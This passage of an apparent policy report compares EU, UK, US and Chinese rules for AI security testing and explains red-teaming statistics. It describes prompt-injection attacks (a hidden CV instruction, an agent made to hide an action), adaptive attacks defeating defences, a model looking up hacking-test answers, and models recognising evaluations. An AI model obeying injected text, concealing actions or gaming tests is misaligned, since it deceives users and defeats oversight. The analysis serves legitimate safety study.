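In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, slightly less than two years later. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Work on the cybersecurity standard also started late. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project record from the German standards institute DIN, gives a start date of 2 October 2024, about seventeen months after the request and seven months before the deadline.

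CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The cybersecurity draft reached its enquiry, when national bodies and other interested parties comment on it, on 7 May 2026. The due date for that step in the standards catalogue was 27 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC now plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, but the Commission would still have to cite it before following it gave a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament timeline, they had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

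CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a measure, which they called exceptional and temporary, to speed up work on AI standards. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave the comments for the next version. This saves months, but a first edition may contain faults that experts have already pointed out.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider changes intended to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, which is still a long time for an AI security test method. The changes would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a back-up when standards are not ready.

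The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, has also called for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because these bodies, rather than elected legislators, will decide most of what Article 15 means for an ordinary provider. Without it, outsiders can't see how the drafters reached their decisions, and the supervision that Schuett and colleagues expect of delegated work becomes difficult.

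### The Digital Omnibus moves the deadlines

Without the standards, providers had a general duty but not the promised method for meeting it. EU legislators responded by postponing the duty in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. On 16 June, the European Parliament (2026) adopted the position that became the final text. The act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reports, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied.

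The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. For testing, the extra time was sensible, because providers could not follow a standard that did not exist. But during the sixteen-month delay, a company selling software that sorts job applicants has no duty under Article 15 to make it resist manipulation. If CEN and CENELEC keep to their date, providers will have less than eleven months between the standard's publication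 and the first deadline, and another year's slip would again leave them facing a deadline without a standard.

The Omnibus dates concern high-risk systems. General-purpose models have separate duties, for which the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards by October 2026.

### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The UK government produced a much less detailed text more quickly. It consulted on a draft in May 2024 and published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, based a technical specification on the code in April 2025. It turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, around the end of that year.

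The code and the standard each contain 13 principles, divided into provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Both are voluntary, so "shall" marks what an organisation must do before it can claim to follow them. A customer could require compliance in a contract, which would make the requirements legally binding between the two parties.

The principle on testing and evaluation requires developers to test every model, application and system they release, as part of a security assessment. It also requires the organisations that put a system into operation to test it before deployment, with the developer's support. Testing by the operator is valuable because the operator may connect the system to data and tools that the developer never saw.

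Other parts of the principle are recommendations. Developers and operators should use independent testers whose skills suit the system, and developers should pass their findings to operators. Developers should also check whether a user could work out non-public details of the model or its training data from the outputs, or gain unintended influence over the system. The recommendations do not prescribe an attack technique, a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate. Separate guidance gives examples of how organisations might meet the provisions.

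Provisions this general should still apply as new attacks appear, but they also permit very different amounts of work. One developer could try a few dozen hostile prompts in an afternoon, another could hire specialists for three months, and both could say they had tested the system as part of a security assessment. A customer who knows only that a product follows EN 304 223 cannot tell how thoroughly it was tested.

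EN 304 223 also doesn't fill the gap under the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the standards on high-risk systems, and following ETSI's standard creates no presumption that a system complies with Article 15.

China's TC260 wrote the most exact test of the three and finished fastest, going from first draft to final document in less than five months, so a more detailed test does not always take longer to write. TC260's task was easier because it set numerical requirements only for content and issued its first version as a committee document before turning it into a national standard. CEN and CENELEC have to get dozens of countries to agree on how to test resistance to attack in products as different as exam software and surgical robots. ETSI moved quickly by leaving the choice of test method open.

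| | China: TC260 document and GB/T 45654-2025 | EU: Article 15 and draft prEN 18282 | UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Random samples from question banks that the provider writes; document reviews for defences against attack | Provider's own threat analysis, then several listed kinds of security test | Testing within a security assessment, with no fixed technique |
| **Frequency** | Question banks updated monthly; new assessment after important updates | Not fixed in Article 15; the draft uses life-cycle triggers | Before release and before deployment; again after major updates |
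| **Pass mark** | 90% acceptable answers; 95% and 5% for the two refusal tests; none for resistance to attack | None in Article 15; a short clause on acceptance criteria in the draft | None |
| **Assessor** | Provider or outside agency, with a report to the authorities | Provider for most stand-alone systems; outside bodies for many regulated products | Developer and operator; independent testers recommended |
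| **Time to write or revise** | Under 5 months from first draft to final document; 14 more months to the revised national standard | 44 months from the Commission's request to planned publication | About a year and a half from the UK draft to the European Standard |

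## Which laws leave the developer to design the tests?

California's law on the most powerful AI models requires each large developer to publish its own method of looking for catastrophic risks, but does not specify any tests. The state can penalise a developer that departs from its published method. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union demands more, but also leaves most of the choice of method to developers. The US federal government has prepared a secret, voluntary test of models' hacking ability.

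### Who falls under California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law was the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier models.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties. The EU's compute threshold for its stricter duties is lower, at 10^25 (DLA Piper, 2025).

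Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

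This definition covers only part of what security testers look for. It could cover a model that attacks a power grid on its own, but it excludes the same attack when a criminal closely directs the model, although AISI's tests of offensive capability matter for both. It also excludes prompt injection against an ordinary office assistant unless that leads to one of the listed disasters.

### A framework the developer writes and must then follow

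A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. It must explain how the developer sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews those assessments and protections before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased model weights against theft, the response to incidents, and risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The remaining topics are recognised standards, internal governance and the conditions for updating the framework.

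The law sets no standard for how good any of these practices must be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers must state "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. For example, one developer might promise three months of testing by a specialist firm, while another might say that it consults outside assessors when it sees fit.

The developer must then comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty but also gives lawyers a reason to make the promise vague. The developer that promised three months of outside testing breaks the law if it stops after two, while the one that made a vague promise can hardly break it. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

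| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | Large frontier developers | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework and the reason for it | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Before or at release |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
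| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |

A smaller frontier developer's report on a new model contains little more than contact details, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A large developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

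The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers theft of model weights and loss of control over a model only if they result in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without triggering the duty, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. On the published facts, the 2026 tests in which models broke into outsiders' real systems would probably not have been reportable either.

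### Penalties and yearly updates

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue.

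SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report dangers or violations to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. These protections matter more than they would under a law with inspectors, because SB 53 gives no state body the power to test a model or demand access to one.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature then decides whether to act. Because the recommendations cover only these definitions, the review could lead to changes in who must publish a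 framework, but it doesn't address the quality of the testing described in it.

### The vetoed bill and the other states

California had nearly enacted a stricter law a year earlier. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety and security protocol before training began and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

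The auditor's task was to check compliance with the act. In the terms used by Brundage and colleagues, this was closer to verification than to evaluation, since the auditor did not have to attack the model. Even so, an outsider would have seen the developer's records and could have discovered that it had skipped a promised test. Under SB 53, a developer describes its approach to outside assessment but can decide how much outside assessment to have.

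Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports that he shared the bill's goals but objected that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities. He then convened a working group, which published its recommendations in June 2025. SB 53 came next, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047.

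New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the Californian model but has stricter enforcement. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports, which gives officials a reason to build expertise.

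Illinois has since joined them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

### The European Union's duties for the largest models

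The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems covered by Article 15. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

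Unlike SB 53, Article 55 explicitly requires the provider to test, but it does not specify which attacks to try, how many to try or what result is acceptable. These models have no harmonised standards yet, so the reference to standardised protocols is less precise than it sounds. For now, a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while those that do not sign it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

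The code's safety and security chapter consists mainly of process-based rules. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, identifies and analyses systemic risks, and decides whether they are acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. Before releasing a model, it reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. The signatory must always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. Cyber offence includes help with large, sophisticated attacks directed by people, so the code covers the criminal whom SB 53's definition leaves out.

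The code also says that evaluators must try at least as hard as realistic attackers would to draw out what a model can do, and that they need enough time, computing power and access to do it. These conditions address Schuett and colleagues' worry that a careless test could make a dangerous model look harmless. However, the code does not prescribe a question bank like TC260's or a numerical pass mark.

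Besides evaluating a model themselves, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. They do not need the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment for the risk in question, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, they must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

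Both exceptions are reasonable. A small update to a safe model may not need another outside evaluation, and few evaluators are qualified to judge whether a model could attack critical infrastructure. But the developer is the first to decide whether its new model is similar enough to the old one and whether a candidate evaluator is qualified. How well the exceptions work therefore depends largely on how closely the AI Office checks the developer's reasons.

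Signatories have more freedom in securing the model itself. Each sets a security goal by naming the attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and disloyal insiders. The code lists measures for protecting weights and limiting access. A signatory can replace a listed measure with its own, for example because its computer systems are organised differently, if the replacement achieves the same objective.

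OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What the Commission can now enforce

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from providers. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including the source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

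Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's power to evaluate models is an even bigger difference from California. A European provider can choose its own adversarial tests, but it must expect that the Commission may run others. That gives it a reason to test thoroughly even though Article 55 is vague. The deterrent depends on the skill of the Commission's testers, and if the Commission seldom used the power, developers would largely be assessing themselves.

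### Voluntary tests by governments

The federal government's approach is based on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. It instructs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

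The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered and work with it to select "trusted partners" that receive a covered model early. Developers can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to those partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

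Under the order, the government designs the test and the developer decides whether to take it, the reverse of California's arrangement. The test covers only offensive capability, and the order doesn't address whether an outsider could manipulate the model or steal data through it.

On 3 August, a White House official said that the administration had finalised the tests, but gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration met large AI companies the next day. The framework would exempt "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so the developer cannot take it back if the government finds a danger after release. On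 security grounds alone, testing before release seems more important for open models than for closed ones.

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued for the text. On 30 October, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 relevant records it had found, including a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It cited national security and confidential business information, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026),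 published on 6 November, found no court ruling on those grounds.

The index of withheld records gives some evidence that the government is already managing early access. It lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first is dated about five weeks before the framework.

Commentators dispute how voluntary the arrangement is. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in June an export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials had to approve each partner's access. The article cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, as saying that a company cannot really refuse once the White House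 sees a national security risk in its model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that Protect Democracy wants rigorous tests of frontier models but objects to the executive branch using secret rules to choose which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without a statute or public oversight. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that mainly large companies have seen the rules, so a newcomer with a powerful closed model would have to guess what the government expects.

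The government has good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have not seen. But this doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework. The government could publish who may submit a model, how long the review takes and what happens after a bad result, while keeping the test classified.

In the UK, AISI also built up its testing through voluntary cooperation with developers, despite government plans for binding rules. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in July 2024 the new government repeated that it intended to legislate. AISI's published reports show outsiders which simulated networks a model can break into, information the American framework does not provide.

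### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It argues that if legislators act before they understand the risks, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose what they do. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws.

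This fits Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with broad duties and add detail as practice matures. It also answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because published frameworks let officials compare several companies' methods before choosing any.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that little in such laws can be enforced without outside verification. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help. Its staff run the test over a weekend with poor tools, the model fails to break in, and the developer publishes an accurate summary. The developer has kept its promise and published nothing false, so the Attorney General has little to sue over, even if a competent tester could have shown within a week that the model was dangerous.

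Supporters of SB 53 can reply that publication itself puts pressure on companies. Customers, researchers and journalists can ask why one company's test took a weekend and another's took a month. An employee who knows that the results are misleading can go to the Attorney General, and a penalty for deception would hurt a company more by damaging its reputation than by taking $1 million. Supporters can also argue that mandatory audits are premature until experts agree on what a good test looks like, because auditors would have no standard to apply.

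The first reply works only if the summaries contain enough detail to compare, and the law does not specify their length or level of detail. The second is a good reason not to prescribe a method yet, but a weaker reason to deny outsiders access to the model. The EU's code leaves much of the method open but still requires independent evaluators in most cases. An outsider with access could have repeated the weekend test with better tools, and legislators would have learned more from that than from the developer's summary.

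Ziosi and co-authors accept part of this criticism. They write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they don't regard SB 53 as the final stage. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer now works for Anthropic, an adviser for OpenAI, and another writer for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

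The companies disagree about how much outside control they want. According to 高, OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace differing state laws, while Anthropic supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models. Google proposes an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits. Bills in Congress would settle some of these questions.

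California will get its first chance to learn from its own law on 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin producing annual reports on critical safety incidents. The reports must be anonymised and aggregated, and the law defines an incident so narrowly that the first report may cover few of them. Legislators who want to know which tests work will have to rely mostly on the documents that developers choose to write.

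## What can red-teaming and penetration testing show, and can a law fix the method?

A red-team exercise or penetration test can prove that a system is vulnerable, but not that it is secure. How much a clean result means depends on what the testers knew, how long they tried and what they counted as a success. Californian and European law leave most of these decisions to the developer, even though some of the decisions can change the result severalfold.

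### A penetration test from scope to retest

Suppose a recruitment company hires specialists to try to break into its website, which stores applicants' CVs in a database. The company and the testers first agree on the scope, which might include the website and database but exclude the payroll system. They also write rules of engagement, covering when the testers may attack, what they must not damage and whom to call if the site goes down. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to copy this joint planning. They point out that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't even protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

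The two sides then agree on a threat model, which describes the attacker the test will imitate. An anonymous applicant would attack differently from a resentful employee with a password. The two sides also decide what access the testers get and how long they have, say ten working days. Testers will usually find more in ten days with the source code than in ten days of guessing from outside, so a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the system is secure if the testers saw only the public pages.

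On the fourth day, a tester discovers that the database treats text typed into the site's search box as a command. Security specialists call this SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. The tester copies one applicant's record as proof and stops. Scoring is easy because the tester either obtained the record or did not. After the testers report the flaw and the company's programmers fix it, the testers repeat the attack, try variations and record whether any still work.

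### A red-team exercise with the same steps

The company also has an AI assistant that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an NCSC article by David C, describes the obvious attack on such a system, in which an applicant hides a line in the CV instructing the model to approve it.

A red team testing the assistant goes through the same steps but has more to decide at each one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed record of such decisions in a public competition. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with AISI, several developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The study reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

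The testing covered 41 scenarios. Each gave an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) an ordinary task, and gave the attacker one place to insert text and a harmful action to make the agent take. In one, the agent summarises a user's email, and the attacker tries to make it mark an urgent message as read without telling the user.

The organisers gave attackers more knowledge than most criminals would have. Participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn to cause it, so they could not build up an attack over a long exchange. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but a more skilled team competing for more than a share of a $40,000 prize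 fund might have done better.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model assessed whether the agent's final reply concealed it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program recorded the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment check, so the published attack success rate was 8.5 per cent. A company concerned mainly with stolen data would want the higher figure.

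The choice of denominator matters even more. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it to the judges, so the 8,648 successful attacks make up 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5 per cent of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, and readers would draw very different conclusions.

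Retesting is harder too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time, a single rerun after a repair has a 50 per cent chance of failing even if the repair did nothing. Testers would need five failures in a row to bring that chance down to about 3 per cent.

### Why the website's repair lasts

Programmers can remove the SQL injection flaw by sending the command and the applicant's text to the database separately. The database then cannot run the text as a command, whatever the applicant types. Repairs to ordinary software sometimes fail, but programmers can find every place where the site queries the database, and a tester can check each one.

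A language model has no equivalent separation. It only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, in a single sequence that contains both the company's text and the applicant's. Developers can mark the CV as untrusted, filter out suspicious text or train the model to give priority to its instructions. Each measure makes an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks it very possible that no measure will ever stop prompt injection completely. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can always reword them.

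David C recommends using ordinary software outside the model to limit what a manipulated model can do. When a model reads text from a stranger, it should have no more privileges than the stranger has. The recruitment company could let its assistant write a score and a short comment but block it from sending email or opening other applicants' files. A penetration tester can confirm that these blocks work, much as with the repaired search box. Hidden text could still win an unsuitable applicant an interview, and testing can give the company only a success rate for that risk.

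### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts on the assistant and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The testers can therefore rule out a success rate above roughly 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not a lower one. In general, n attempts without a success rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

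Even a small success rate matters, because an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1 per cent, that comes to about 9.5 per cent in 100 attempts and 63 per cent in 1,000.

| Success rate per attempt | Failed attempts in a row needed to rule it out | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
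| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.3% | about 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | about 300 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | about 30 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 0.3 per cent row shows that even after 1,000 failed attempts to break a system, an attacker could still have a 95 per cent chance of breaking it in the next 1,000. The bottom row shows why China's 90 per cent pass mark for content is unsuitable as a standard for resistance to attack.

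Both calculations assume independence, meaning that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Real attempts depart from this in two ways. First, some targets are harder than others, so a formula that uses the average rate overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, five kinds of attack on an agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average at the first attempt. If every attempt had a 57 per cent chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The measured rate after 25 attempts was 80 per cent, because repetition helped far less with some kinds of attack than with others.

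The formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns. Suppose that, after 100 failed attempts, the attacker finds a method that works one time in ten. The next ten attempts then have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, while the formula with p = 0.1 per cent predicts 1 per cent. Something like this may have happened in the 2026 competition. Successes against several models came faster after thousands of attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and reused them. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

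The 0.3 per cent limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If all 1,000 came from an old list, the result gives no upper limit on how often newly invented attacks would succeed.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence under test, while a fixed test set uses the same attacks on every system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, generally after testing with fixed sets or with automated attacks not designed around how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that repeatedly revised attacks based on earlier results, and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

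Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. Two defences let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks but over 95 per cent of adaptive ones. Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers but was not essential. One defence failed against 76 per cent of attacks designed without that knowledge and 95 per cent of those designed with it. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated method succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

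Because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, the study shows that these defences can fail but not what resources a criminal would need to break them. The success rates come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The filters among the twelve defences can still stop clumsy attackers. The study's main lesson is that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks did not predict how well a defence would hold up against someone who had studied it.

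CAISI found a similar gap in a commercially available model. The strongest attack in an existing test suite succeeded 11 per cent of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and AISI staff then developed new attacks for that model using one group of tasks and tested them on another group they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on the second group, which showed that it worked beyond the tasks used to develop it. Anyone can repeat this procedure on a later model with different attacks, so it is easier to write into a rule than the attacks themselves.

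A fixed list of attacks can still be a hard test while it is new. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition that produced 1.8 million attempts. The organisers kept 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

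Lists lose this power as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, says that the company has retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models score near the maximum.

OpenAI's results for Astra also show how much the findings of two current tests can differ. In the company's own automated test of hidden instructions, the model resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks saved from its 2026 competitions and estimated that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repetition explains only part of the difference, since a 0.21 per cent chance of success per attempt gives about a 3 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. The attacks and the set-up also differed. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red,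 the family of automated attackers it also uses to train its models, and a model should do relatively well against attackers it has practised on.

Independent lists of attacks can also become practice material. Dziemian and colleagues give each developer the attacks that succeeded against its models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a better score the next year could reflect either general resistance or familiarity with those attacks. To keep the list useful, the organisers have published only 95 of the successful attacks and plan to hold new competitions regularly.

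In tests of offensive capability, a model that has seen the answers looks more dangerous than it is. CAISI found that GPT-5 looked up a solution online three times, and OpenAI's o3 once, while attempting a public set of 40 hacking challenges. In a test of defences, a leaked list of tests makes the system look safer than it is, which is the more worrying mistake for a regulator.

Unlike open red-teaming, fixed lists are cheap to run and allow comparison between models. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, were tested with the same 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan. With open red-teaming, a developer that hires a brilliant team may report more failures than one that hires a mediocre team, even if its model is more secure. A competition reduces this problem by having the same participants attack every model, with the models' names disguised. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale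 Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model. But participants' effort is uneven, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and a language model may also behave differently when tested, without anyone having planned it. AISI measures how readily models recognise tests by counting how often a model's output mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and by asking models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use.

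Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used both methods on simulated coding work. When the simulation copied ordinary tasks from AISI's own staff, models could barely tell it from real work, and the best model chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Even in the improved simulation, models found it much easier to recognise a test when the scenario offered a chance to sabotage safety research. More realistic detail can't fully solve this, because the situations that worry testers most are often ones a model would rarely meet in ordinary work.

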